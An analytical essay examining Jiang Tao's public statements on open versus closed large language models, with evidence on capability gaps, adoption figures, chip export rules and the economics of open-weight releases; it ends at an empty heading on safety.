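# Jiang Tao's case for open-source large language models over closed ones

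## Who Jiang Tao is and what he has said in public about open models

Jiang Tao (蒋涛) is a Chinese programmer and entrepreneur who founded CSDN, a community site for software developers, in 1999. He has long promoted open-source software in China, and since 2023 he has spoken in public about how large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, will affect programmers. Some companies keep their models closed, holding them on their own servers and selling access, while others release open models that anyone can download. Jiang has a reputation for championing open models, but few of his own statements are on record, so it is hard to tell exactly what he has claimed for them. He never says outright in those statements that open models will overtake closed ones.

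### Career and posts

Jiang's fullest account of himself dates from 12 December 2023, when the trade newspaper *China Electronics News* gave a page to open source. *开源发展与开发者* (陈, 王 and 蒋, 2023) consists of separate signed articles by Chen Haibo, Wang Chenglu and Jiang. Chen and Wang write about the operating system OpenHarmony, and their views should not be read as Jiang's. Jiang describes more than 30 years of programming, including work on the Giant handwriting computer, Kingsoft's dictionary program PowerWord and a popular video player from the company Herosoft. He writes that this work taught him how complex software is and how much he owed to open-source code from around the world. He considers a good project to be a community of developers as well as a store of code.

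He signed the article as vice-chair of the China Open Source Software Promotion Union, a national body. Earlier, in October 2021, a CSDN forum notice listed him as deputy secretary-general of another open-source consortium, under the "Innovation China" name, and mentioned a speech he had given in Beijing that September to open its annual awards. By October 2026 he also sat on the council of the OpenAtom Foundation, the Chinese foundation that hosts OpenHarmony, and CSDN had been one of the foundation's "gold" donors since April 2022.

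Jiang also helped to start GOSIM, an international series of open-source meetings. In his 2023 article, he describes it as a volunteer effort to support "grassroots" projects and reports more than 700 participants at its Shanghai meeting that September. The technologist Michael Yuan is also called a founder. According to its own press release, PR Newswire's *May in Paris* (2025), CSDN co-organised the GOSIM conference in Paris in May 2025, which offered sponsorships and promised speakers from projects and companies including DeepSeek and Llama.

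CSDN is very large, though how large depends on what one counts. In a January 2019 speech, transcribed in 环球网's *CSDN 创始人蒋涛:AI 定义的开发者时代* (2019), Jiang said it had more than 60 million registered accounts, or 27 million separate users once the company removed duplicates. His December 2023 article gives 47 million registered users, with 10 million active each month and more than 20,000 joining each day. The later figure probably leaves out duplicates, which would mean that CSDN gained about 20 million users in five years rather than losing 13 million accounts. Jiang adds that CSDN reaches 95% of the world's Chinese-speaking developers and ranks second among developer sites worldwide. He cites no outside count for any of these figures, so they are best read as the company's own.

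CSDN's products include InsCode, a set of online tools for writing, deploying and running programs, and GitCode, a platform like GitHub where developers store and share code. CSDN launched GitCode with Huawei Cloud in 2023.

### Weights, and the two meanings of 开源

A language model consists mostly of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and, with enough computing power, run it on their own machines or train it further for a special purpose. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private, so users can reach it only through an app or a paid interface.

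"Open source" is an older term from software, and it requires more than published weights. Source code is the text that programmers write, and a person who has it can see how a program works and change it. Weights do not allow this in the same way, since nobody can tell from the numbers which data or training steps produced them. *Charting Strategic Directions for Global Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Osborne, 2025), a Linux Foundation report on a GOSIM forum in Paris, sets out the definition of open-source AI adopted by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition for software. The definition requires the weights, the code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, and the training data itself or, failing that, a sufficiently detailed description of it. Participants at the forum disagreed about the definition. Some critics want all the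 training data to be open, while others find even the present requirements too heavy. In the same report, Yuan calls current use of the term "murky" and compares a model published only as weights to a compiled binary, a program that a computer can run but that comes without its source code.

Chinese writers mostly use one word, 开源 (*kaiyuan*, "open source"), for both open-source and open-weight models. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态* (2026), a November article in the *People's Daily*, states that for models the word mostly means open weights, unlike its literal sense in software. The stricter sense is also known in China. An April policy report, *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”* (2025), lists complete code, public parameters and transparent training data as the conditions an open-source model must meet. Chinese also has a separate word for open weights, 开权, which the news site The Paper used in the headline of *AI开权与闭源*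 (2026).

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how the distinction between open-source and open-weight models gets blurred. Moonshot released it on 27 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and 央视网's *焦点访谈｜开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, described it as "fully" 开源 (open source). The report lists what was released: the weights, a technical report and three of the methods used in training. The list doesn't include the training data or the full training code, so on this evidence K3 is an open-weight model with unusually good documentation. The report compares a closed model to a restaurant where customers can only eat in, and an open one to a restaurant that lets them take the ingredients home and change the recipe. This comparison makes K3 sound slightly more open than it is, because a model's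 closest equivalent to ingredients is its training data.

In Jiang's 2023 article, 开源 refers to software whose code people may use under a licence. Three years later, an account of his speeches in Changsha applies the word both to AtomCode, a programming assistant whose source code a CSDN manager had published, and to the model Kimi K3. Because the word can refer to either software or models, Jiang's general support for 开源 does not establish that he has taken a position on models, let alone on whether their makers should publish training data.

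### The register of statements

Jiang Tao has made four relevant public statements since 2023. The source for the Hong Kong speech is a CSDN press release, PR Newswire (2024). The source for the two Changsha speeches is a long article, *CSDN创始人蒋涛：时间第一次可以被采购， 开发者的红利在硅基时间里* (2026), which the Chinese business news site 财讯网 published on 31 October.

| Date | Occasion | Form of the text | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
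| 12 December 2023 | *China Electronics News* | Article signed by Jiang | Open-source software and cloud services in China; large models as the start of a new era for developers |
| 9 April 2024 | Launch of the AGI Open Source Alliance, Hong Kong | Company press release in English, with one direct quotation | How AI changes programming; pooling idle computing power |
| 24 October 2026 | Opening of the 1024 Programmers' Day conference, Changsha | News account with many quotations | AI labour as something a developer can buy; where value lies once models are common property |
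| 25 October 2026 | Course for company executives, Changsha | The same news account | How firms should record their data and decisions so that AI can use them |

The 2023 article is the only one of the four that Jiang signed, and the best evidence of his considered view. Most of it is about software. He argues that after 2013 American companies found a way to make money from open source by running it as a cloud service, which customers call over the internet and pay for by use. Before that year, he writes, only four open-source companies had been worth more than $100 million; by 2023 there were over fifty. Near the end he offers a few slogans about large models, saying that everyone will be a developer and every trade will refine models from its own knowledge. He adds that China and the West now start roughly level because AI is rebuilding all software. He does not compare open models with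 closed ones. The openness he praises is in the underlying code, and the business he admires, paid access over the internet, is also how companies sell closed models.

The Hong Kong speech is less relevant to open models than the name of the occasion suggests. HashKey Group, a digital-asset company, and an organisation called WSDN set up the alliance to support open-source work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Jiang's quoted words are about programming. He said developers used to work with stacks of technical tools but will in future guide AI in ordinary language, so "now is the golden age for developers." The rest is CSDN's paraphrase, in which he recommends an "AGI Open Network" that would gather unused computing power and offer it cheaply to Web3 applications, meaning online services built on blockchains. The alliance had mining machines,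 games consoles and university computers in mind. "Open" here refers to who may contribute and use computing power. Such a network could run open-weight models, but the release contains no argument that it should, or about whether companies should publish their weights.

The Changsha speeches come closest to the subject. Their theme is what Jiang calls "silicon time", the working hours of AI agents, which a person can buy and run in parallel. He discusses open models through the example of Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. According to the account, Harvey builds on the open-source model Kimi K3, adding only further training of its own, and is worth $15.5 billion. Jiang attributes that value to clients' files, the workflows they have built, lawyers' standards for good work, and the corrections that flow back into the system, rather than to the model. "The model is shared; the judgment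 is private," he says, adding that a firm can replace a model but not its judgment. He also advises companies to keep their records in plain text files, so that they lose nothing if they change models or a supplier cuts them off.

This is an argument for treating models as replaceable. Open weights make that easier, since no supplier can withdraw a copy that a firm already holds. But the argument does not settle which kind of model will be more capable. If value really lies in a firm's own data and judgment, it seems to follow that the contest between open and closed models matters less to most businesses than the models' makers suppose, though Jiang does not draw that conclusion in the account.

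The Changsha account should also be read with more care than the signed article. CSDN ran the conference, and the account is admiring throughout. It also covers DevOrder, a service matching developers with paid work that CSDN launched on the day of the first speech. The lines in quotation marks are probably close to what Jiang said. The description of Harvey and K3 is not in quotation marks, so the writer may have chosen the word 开源. Jiang's remark that emergency stops on machinery must stay with conventional controllers is also partly paraphrased.

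Jiang makes a more vivid case for openness in the transcript of a 2019 speech. He tells of a Belgian programmer who read the published paper on AlphaGo, the program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players. The programmer wrote his own version and opened it so that volunteers could help train it. Within months, Jiang says, it played at the highest level in the world, and professionals were learning from it. The story predates the present generation of language models, so it cannot count as a view of them. It does show that he likes open development because many contributors can quickly improve one shared system. The story also depends on AlphaGo's makers having published their method first, which he mentions only briefly.

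The record has nothing from Jiang himself between April 2024 and October 2026. That period includes the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, which drew worldwide attention to Chinese open-weight models. The press release for the Paris conference does not quote him, and the record also has no comment from him on Llama 2 or Alibaba's Qwen models. He runs a news and conference business for developers and very likely discussed the largest events in his field, so the gap more likely reflects what is easy to find than what he said.

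Yuan, who shares the title of GOSIM founder with Jiang, writes in the Linux Foundation report that open source "is poised to win the AI race" on cost, privacy and control. Readers might expect a similar forecast from Jiang, but Yuan's statement doesn't establish what Jiang thinks.

### His commercial interest

Jiang also has a commercial interest in open source. GitCode needs projects to host, and InsCode needs people who build and run software. In 2023 he listed training, headhunting, and incubating and investing in open-source projects among CSDN's other services. CSDN also earns money from events. GOSIM takes sponsors, and the speaker page of PyTorch Day China lists a CSDN senior vice president as chairman of the Machine Learning Summit, another industry conference. When a company publishes a capable model, developers want guides to it, tools for adapting it and places to share the results,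 all of which CSDN is well placed to supply.

CSDN does well when developers are busy, whichever models they use, because those who use closed models also need training and jobs. The Changsha account presents AtomCode as a rival to Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic that runs on closed models. According to the same account, Jiang cited Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as a recent convert to Claude Code. Jiang's other positions may give him a stronger reason to favour open models. As a council member of one open-source foundation and vice-chair of a promotion union, he would find it awkward to argue in public that openness had failed, especially when the Chinese government encourages it.

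Jiang's business interest is a reason to check what he leaves out and where his numbers come from. The 2023 article gives several striking statistics without naming a source, and the Changsha account relies on success stories, though it mentions one customer project that stalled for lack of a legal database. His interest does not make his claims false, and outsiders can measure whether open-weight models match closed ones and whether businesses adopt them faster. Firms that sell access to closed models have an equally clear interest in the opposite conclusion.

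## Whether open models can match or overtake closed ones

People who say that open models are winning may mean that they are good enough for most work, that they match the best closed models, or that they have overtaken them. These claims need very different evidence. An office could use an open model for years even if it trailed the best closed one by a wide margin, as long as the office's work didn't get harder. Open developers would have to eliminate the capability lag, the time they need to match what the best closed model could do, to catch up, and they would have to reach new abilities first to overtake closed models.

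Jiang's own statements give some support to the claim that open models are "good enough", but none to the claim that they have matched closed models or will overtake them. His Changsha remark that the model is shared and the judgment private makes sense only if the models available to any firm are good enough. But it is not an argument for open models, because a closed model that every competitor can rent is shared in much the same sense.

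No public comment by Jiang on Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek has been found, and the Changsha account does not quote him comparing Kimi K3 with a closed model.

### The level start

Jiang comes closest to a forecast when he writes about countries. He begins his 2023 article by observing that developers assemble most software from existing open-source parts, which he says make up 90% of a program's code. He writes that Western countries used to lead in open-source and cloud software because they had the advantage in markets and capital, but that China is now roughly level because AI is rebuilding all software. He expects Chinese software and technology to rise over the next decade, and contrasts this rise in engineers and code with China's earlier one in factories and material goods.

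It is doubtful that rebuilding software would give everyone a level start. If AI makes old software obsolete, a company that owns a lot of it loses part of its advantage. But the Western strengths Jiang names, markets and capital, would survive the rebuilding. They may even matter more, since training a large model takes a lot of money and computing power.

Leading figures in Chinese AI were more cautious two years later. In January 2026, Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* reported on a discussion in which people from Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and the Beijing company Zhipu put the chance of China taking the lead at no more than 20%. They were probably speaking at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua University. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* also covers the summit. The speakers had strong commercial reasons to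 sound confident, so their low estimate deserves some weight.

Even if China and the West did start level, it wouldn't follow that open models beat closed ones, because each side has developers of both kinds. In 2023 the American company Meta published the weights of Llama 2, while China's Baidu kept its ERNIE model closed. If ERNIE had gone on to beat every rival, China would have led with a closed model. Both sides still release open models in 2026. Hu Dingkun's commentary *开源AI的竞争不是“零和博弈”* (2026), in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, lists new ones from France's Mistral and America's Thinking Machines Lab beside those from China's Moonshot and Tencent.

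Xinmin Weekly (2025) reports that when DeepSeek released R1, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said open-source models were overtaking closed ones but China was not overtaking the United States. LeCun's employer developed Llama, and the evidence was a single model that, by the magazine's account, came close to OpenAI's o1 or perhaps beat it. Still, LeCun made a claim about open models that Jiang's article never makes.

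To argue that open models would overtake closed ones from an equal start, Jiang would also need the premise that publishing models makes them improve faster than keeping them private does. His 2019 story about volunteers training a Go program suggests that he would find this premise attractive. Some evidence from language models also supports it. Hu reports that Thinking Machines trained Inkling 2 Small partly on reasoning traces (a model's written-out working) collected from Kimi K3. An earlier Inkling model learned from text generated by Kimi K2.5, and its design borrowed from that of DeepSeek-V3. Mistral's new model, Le Chonk, also drew on DeepSeek's design.

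But closed labs can read what open ones publish. The *People's Daily* article credits DeepSeek with improving the "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text, and adds that developers around the world then explored the same approach. A closed lab can adopt such an idea and keep its own improvements private. The argument therefore needs a stronger premise, that open developers gain more from one another than closed labs gain from reading all their work and adding private research to it. The borrowing Hu describes shows that open developers learn from one another, but not whether they gain more than closed labs do.

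### Li, Zhou and Baidu's change of course

Two Chinese executives argued about this more directly than Jiang did. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had said that open-sourcing large models made no sense and that closed ones would have a growing advantage as the technology advanced. In April 2024 Zhou Hongyi, head of the security company 360, told a forum at Harvard that claims that open models were inferior were "nonsense". Many people took this as a reply to Li, according to Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024).

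Both sides had business reasons for their views. According to Caixin's summary of its article, Li argued that it is hard to profit from open models after such heavy investment, and Baidu offered toolkits for building applications on its closed model. Alibaba published its Qwen models and hoped to sell cloud services to their users. The same summary says that Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang province, found closed models too costly and risky, and by the end of 2023 was running a design system on Qwen-72B, which Liu found as accurate as the closed alternatives. One designer's experience with one kind of work supports the claim that open models are "good enough", but it doesn't show how the strongest models compare on the hardest tasks.

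Baidu then changed course. *为什么开源对确保人工智能领域的竞争至关重要?* (2025), an April column by the investor Zhuang Sihao, reports that the company open-sourced ERNIE after DeepSeek's success. Zhuang was probably referring to the announcement, since Baidu published the ERNIE 4.5 weights at the end of June. The decision counts heavily against Li's view that opening a model makes no commercial sense. It is weaker evidence about capability. Even if the best closed models keep their lead, a company may publish its own model because rivals are giving away comparable ones and it can no longer charge much for it.

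### Why a closing gap can mislead

Li had predicted that the gap between open and closed models would grow, but later observers have more often described it as shrinking. In *Charting a path forward for global collaboration in open source AI*, an account of a GOSIM forum, Osborne (2025) wrote that open models were "rapidly catching up" in performance. How much this means depends on how performance is tested.

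Suppose the ability of closed models rises by 10 points a year, and open models follow the same path six months later. The gap is the yearly gain times the lag, 10 × 0.5, so open models stay 5 points behind for as long as this continues. Now suppose everyone uses a test with a maximum score of 100.

| Time (invented figures) | Closed: true ability | Open: true ability | Closed: test score | Open: test score | Gap on the test |
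|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 85 | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| After 12 months | 100 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| After 18 months | 105 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| After 24 months | 110 | 105 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gap on the test disappears between the twelfth and eighteenth months, although open developers haven't gained any time on their rivals. A shrinking gap on an old test is therefore weak evidence that open models are overtaking closed ones.

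A gap in points can also mislead in the other direction. If progress speeds up to 20 points a year and the lag stays at six months, the gap doubles to 10 points. The scores could then show Li's growing edge even though open developers were still only six months behind. To overtake closed models, open models have to improve faster. At 12 points a year against 10, they would close a 5-point gap in two and a half years and lead from then on. Good evidence that they were improving faster would come from a test repeated over several generations of models and hard enough that no model is near the maximum score.

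### The comparisons from 2026

In *大模型产业的开源与闭源之争* (2026), a column published by Caixin on 30 September, Chen Long calls July a second "DeepSeek moment" on the grounds that the open models released that month, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8, each matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on coding and agent tasks (jobs in which a model takes a series of actions by itself). Chen gives no scores and names no test. Chen dates Anthropic's commercial surge in coding from the start of 2026, so if Chen is right, open developers took about half a year or less to catch up with Opus 4.7 in that field. However, Opus 4.7 may not have been the best closed model by July.

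Longer-term evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, the investor Tunguz (2026) tracked ratings on Chatbot Arena from 2023 to July 2026. Users of the site compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings like those used in chess. Tunguz found that open models have repeatedly caught up with closed ones, first with DeepSeek R1, then with two of Zhipu's GLM models and Kimi K3, but "have not materially led." Each time, a closed lab moved ahead again. This is better evidence than a single snapshot because it shows the pattern repeating. Elo ratings aren't capped at 100, but they depend on what voters can notice. If two models both answer everyday questions well, their ratings will be close even when one is much better at a week-long programming job.

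According to these two accounts, open models sometimes match closed ones on some measures and then fall behind again. That is enough to refute the old belief that open models can never match closed ones, which Hu says Chinese companies have overturned. Hu also quotes a prediction by Arthur Mensch, the founder of Mistral, that open source will win in the end. The two accounts don't support that prediction, and Mensch's company sells services around open models.

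Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* is more doubtful about the future. On whether open models can keep up with closed labs, it says "the obvious answer is that no, they won't," meaning that they won't keep up in every area. It also rejects a popular prediction that all models will reach a ceiling and open ones will then catch up completely. That prediction requires a ceiling on ability itself, which is a much bigger assumption than the ceiling on the test in the invented example above.

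Since those comparisons, both sides have released stronger models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Hu places it near the front of open models, and the *People's Daily* calls it the largest open model by number of parameters, but neither compares it with a closed model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also came out in November, so a match with Opus 4.7 in July does not show that open models match the best closed ones in December. Chen's dates suggest that open models lag by some months. A firmer figure would require an independent tester, such as Artificial Analysis or Epoch AI, to score K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max on the same hard tests as Fable 5.2 and Astra. Developers had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen by mid-2025, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, but popularity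 cannot replace such tests because people also choose a model for being free and easy to adapt.

The claim that open models are "good enough" has firmer support. Wang Tiezhen, who worked with Chinese labs at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, argues in DeepTech's *对话前Hugging Face王铁震* (2026) that today's open models would suffice even if nobody updated them again. Wang has an interest in making this argument, having since joined Inferact, a company that makes open models easier to run. But in the same interview Wang wonders whether this is the "darkest hour" for open models. Companies with closed models update them very quickly and are using lower costs to move into the part of the market where open ones did best. Meanwhile, early open models could run on a single gaming card, but a current one may need eight rented data-centre chips. A firm that finds an open model adequate may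 still choose a closed one that does the same job for less.

### Chips and the lag

American export policy may now lengthen the lag. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese labs had been using data centres abroad to use Nvidia chips without importing them. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

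Slower releases matter because closed labs keep improving in the meantime. Suppose a new open model starts three months behind the best closed one. The lag will grow to nine months if its successor takes six months to arrive, and to fifteen if it takes a year. Releases from other labs would fill part of that interval, and the rule does not stop American or French companies from publishing open models. Chinese labs may also come to depend less on Nvidia. The *People's Daily* reports that Meituan, a delivery company, released a trillion-parameter model in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese hardware. Training at that size is evidently possible without American chips, though it is less clear that labs can keep pace with Anthropic and OpenAI that way.

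The rule is also relevant to Jiang's claim of a level start. The United States was already restricting sales of advanced chips to China when he wrote in 2023, but his article does not mention chips.

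## Why he expects openness to speed adoption

Jiang says more about how openness spreads a technology than about how it improves the technology's quality. In his 2023 article, he makes the argument about software, starting with his figure that 90% of a program's code comes from open-source work. At that rate, a company that writes 10,000 lines itself would end up with a program of 100,000. This saves a lot of effort, though less than nine-tenths, because someone still has to choose the parts, make them work together and keep them up to date.

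Licences make this saving widely available. Jiang writes that many of them allow more or less free use, so every industry can build on the same tools. He credits these tools with giving China's internet its technical foundation.

Jiang expects cloud services that charge by use to pay for the free code. He argues that the American market has solved the problem of making money from open source, because the number of open-source companies worth more than $100 million has grown from four to over fifty since 2013. He doesn't name the companies, and the rise partly reflects a decade in which investors paid more for technology companies of every kind. The solution was also less secure than this growth suggests. By 2021 MongoDB and Elastic, two of the best-known companies of this type, had both moved to stricter licences because cloud providers were selling services based on their code. Users still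 benefited from the free code, but the companies that wrote it struggled to keep the income from running it as a service.

Jiang expects large models to make everyone a developer and to produce millions of applications, but he doesn't say whether those models will be open. To conclude from his argument that open models will speed the spread of AI, one has to assume that published weights work much like published code. Others make that connection. The *People's Daily*, for instance, argues that a business can download a capable model instead of paying to train one, adapt it to a particular task, and run it on its own servers if its data is sensitive.

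### Where weights work like code

*开源，如何站上AI时代的C位？* (吴, 周 and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of this kind of reuse. One comes from an interview with Gao Xuetian, an engineer who wanted to run Alibaba's Qwen1.5 on a local machine in 2024. The compressed version kept printing exclamation marks, so Gao trained the model further and shared the result on ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site. Gao has since published 179 adapted models there, with more than 7.2 million downloads. The article also describes a new robotics institute in Ningbo that uses open models so it can spend its limited money on the robots' functions. A member of Nigeria's sugar development council, which is testing Qwen on climate data, cites data security and cost as the reasons for choosing an open model.

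The owner of a closed model can also offer a free trial, and some owners let customers pay to train a private version. But customers can't run the model on their own machines or publish what they make from it. Singapore's national AI programme did both with Qwen when it built Sea-Lion v4, a model for South-East Asian languages.

Gao's repair also shows a limit of the comparison with software. A programmer who finds a fault in open-source code can correct the line and send the change to the project, and everyone gets it in the next release. Nobody can find a line in a model's weights that prints exclamation marks, so Gao had to change the model's behaviour by training it, and ended up with a separate model. Improvements to derivative models therefore don't collect in one shared copy as corrections to Linux do. The original maker can learn from them, but has to apply what it learns in its own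 next round of training. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report, makes the general point that models develop differently from traditional software, so the benefits of opening them need a separate explanation.

### The cost of running them

The other difference is that an ordinary program costs very little to run once written, while a large model needs expensive chips for every answer. Jiang's 2024 proposal for a network of idle computers is relevant because free weights are of little use to someone who can't afford to run them. In PR Newswire's account, though, the broader promise to reduce the cost of AI computing comes from the AGI Open Source Alliance, not Jiang.

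Large models would run slowly under this plan. Suppose a model is too big for one games console, so the network splits it among twenty. For each new word, the consoles have to pass results from one to the next over home internet connections, and they can't start the following word until they finish. Data centres avoid most of this delay by placing chips close together and joining them with very fast links. According to 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*, DeepSeek generates text on tightly linked groups of 64 to 128 chips. Scattered machines could still run small models that fit on one device, or do jobs that aren't urgent.

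Running a model cheaply also takes skill, which model makers used to keep to themselves. APPSO's *DeepSeek把自家“印钞机”开源了，这才是真的OpenAI* (2026) describes smaller hosting companies that bought chips and downloaded open weights, but used the chips so inefficiently that their sales didn't cover the electricity bill. Some secretly gave customers a cheaper model. On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its own models, and reported that each chip could bring in $38 an hour at its off-peak prices.

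As 腾讯科技 points out, that figure is theoretical, because DeepSeek multiplied the amount of text a cluster can process by DeepSeek's public prices. DeepSeek also held back several components, and DeepInfer mainly suits one model, V4.1 Flash. Even so, other companies can read, correct and reuse DeepInfer, because it is ordinary source code. Jiang's argument from software applies more directly to programs like this than to the model weights they run.

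### AtomCode

AtomCode, the coding agent that Jiang used as his opening example in Changsha, is also a program, not a model. According to 财讯网, a CSDN executive with years of experience managing engineers built it in 28 days. AI wrote all 40,000 lines of code, while the executive set the direction, reviewed the code and rejected what was wrong. AtomCode became open source on 18 April 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code. 财讯网 reports 49 outside contributors, two releases a week and 367,000 downloads after eleven weeks.

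The build time is impressive, but it doesn't show that everyone can now be a developer, since the builder already knew how to judge code. The number of users is hard to estimate from the downloads. According to AtomCode's page on GitCode, the site's counter includes every copy, update and release file. If the 367,000 came from a counter like that, and each user downloaded two releases a week for eleven weeks, AtomCode would have had about 17,000 users. The contributors are better evidence for Jiang's view of open source, because outsiders can only improve code they can read.

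None of these numbers concerns open models. AtomCode's English introduction lists closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI among those it works with, alongside models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. It says tool use is only partly supported for models that run on the user's own machine through a program called Ollama. Of the recent changes on the GitCode page in June that credited an AI, most credited Claude Opus, a closed model, and one credited Alibaba's Qwen-Coder. Another entry in the project's log credits the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. So an open-source tool grew quickly with a good deal of help from a closed model.

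Jiang could fairly reply that AtomCode makes it easy to replace Claude with an open model. Testing that would require data on how AtomCode's users divide their work between open and closed models. According to the Changsha account, AtomCode processes nearly 200 billion tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text) a day, but the account doesn't give a breakdown by model.

### What the usage figures count

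By November 2026, download and traffic figures for Chinese open models were very large. The *People's Daily* reports total downloads, using a figure from China's industry ministry, and traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, announced the figure for Qwen at a conference in Wuzhen.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts | What it misses |
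|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of Chinese open models | More than 10 billion in total | Each time a person or an automated system fetches a model's files | Whether anyone then used the model; people who use it through a host and download nothing |
| Derivatives of Qwen | More than 330,000 | Published models that someone made from a Qwen model | Private adaptations; whether anyone uses the published ones |
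| Chinese models on OpenRouter | 119.1 trillion tokens, 9–15 November | Text that the models processed for customers of one service | Models on firms' own machines; access bought directly from the maker; the number of people |

By Tsai's count, Qwen's more than 470 models have been downloaded 4 billion times. The number of Qwen derivatives has nearly tripled, from about 113,000 in mid-2025 by Hugging Face's count to 330,000, if the two counts use the same method. This is good evidence that many developers find Qwen worth adapting, but it doesn't show how many. Gao alone has published 179 models, and about 1,850 people publishing that many each could have produced the total. Wang Tiezhen also thinks the total needs to be broken down.

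DeepTech's interview with Wang suggests why the number keeps growing. Researchers told Wang that Qwen responds well to further training, and instructions for getting good results are easy to find because so many people have trained it. Someone who picks a different model has to work out how to train it alone. Open-source software spreads in much the same way, and this seems the most convincing reason to extend Jiang's argument to models.

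OpenRouter comes closer to measuring real use, because its customers pay for most of what they run. But it is a small part of the market, and its customers are developers who like to compare models and prices. Its 119.1 trillion tokens a week for Chinese models is about 17 trillion a day, while the *People's Daily* puts daily use within China alone at more than 500 trillion. The figure also includes both open and closed models, and it leaves out local use, which is one of the main advantages of having the weights.

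Wang Zhiyuan (2026) reports in *闭源和开源正在撞上* that Chinese open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from under 2% in early 2025 to 46% in June 2026. Customers there can easily switch between open and closed models, and many did. It is hard to say how much of the rise was due to openness, since the Chinese models were also cheap and improving fast.

None of these measures shows that AI as a whole spread faster because some models were open. ChatGPT gained a huge number of users as a closed service. A fairer test would take a model that started closed and was later opened, such as Baidu's ERNIE, and compare its growth before and after the change with that of similar models that stayed closed.

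CSDN has taken part in a more systematic study with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Linux Foundation's AI and data group. Lin (2025), BAAI's chief engineer, described it in the abstract of a talk in California that March. Over six months, the partners collected nearly 100,000 data points from Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope on contributions to open models, data, evaluation and supporting software. The abstract lists adoption around the world and gaps in collaboration as topics, but gives no results. Even a thorough study of those three sites would be weak evidence on whether openness speeds adoption, because it would leave out most people who use closed models.

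### Wang Tiezhen's objections

Wang Tiezhen has promoted open models for years, so his doubts about how quickly they will spread are harder to dismiss. DeepTech attributes three worries to him, apart from safety.

There are now too many new models for any of them to attract the attention that DeepSeek R1 did. This is a problem for a company that hopes to make its name with a launch. It matters less to users, who need only one or two models that suit them and can choose a family such as Qwen that others already know well. Wang's work also makes the surplus easier to manage. He helps model makers give their weights to the developers of popular tools before a release, so that people can run a new model on the first day with software they already have.

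The objection that hardware costs are growing, from one gaming card to eight data-centre chips, is harder to answer. Wang adds that rented chips have become scarcer and more expensive because their owners can earn more by using them. The best reply is that most developers don't need to run the largest models themselves. Anyone with enough chips may host an open model, and developers can then pay by the token. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how this helped Moonshot. The company ran out of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers three days after it presented Kimi K3. Opening the model allowed other companies to serve it on their machines. A developer who rents from a host gives up some privacy and control, but can change hosts and keep the same model, which is rarely as easy with a closed one.

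Wang also fears that closed models are becoming cheap enough to win over users who once chose open ones to save money. Trends reported in Wang Zhiyuan's column support this. The average price customers pay for closed models has been falling, while the cost of using open ones has risen, since free weights still need chips and engineers. Part of that rise may be due to customers moving to larger open models. But Wang Zhiyuan also attributes the falling price of closed models mainly to competition. If open models are responsible for much of that competition, they speed the spread of AI even among firms that never use one. That would be enough to support a claim about adoption in general, though it would do little to help the companies that publish open models.

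Those companies need income, and Wang advises them to work out quickly how to earn it. They could charge by use, as Jiang suggests for software. According to Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026), an unconfirmed transcript of a meeting with investors in May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that open release doesn't hurt the company's revenue. DeepSeek reportedly sets prices that recover its hardware costs in ten months but are too low for outside hosts to profit from the same model. A company that runs its own model more cheaply than anyone else can therefore give away the weights without losing its customers.

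Few companies are in that position, and DeepSeek has since published much of the software behind its advantage. Wang Zhiyuan reports that open models support 33% of active AI applications but receive 4% of the revenue. Zhipu, whose GLM models are among the best open ones, lost almost $500 million in 2025 on revenue of about $107 million. The models already published will remain available whatever happens to their makers. But if those makers can't afford to train new ones, users who want better models will have to turn to closed ones, unless governments or companies with other income pay for the training.

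## What he says about safety and misuse

Jiang's known remarks on safety all come from the two Changsha speeches of October 2026 and concern AI that makes mistakes. His 2023 article, the 2024 press release from Hong Kong and the account of the Changsha speeches do not discuss the misuse of open models.

### Emergency stops and signatures

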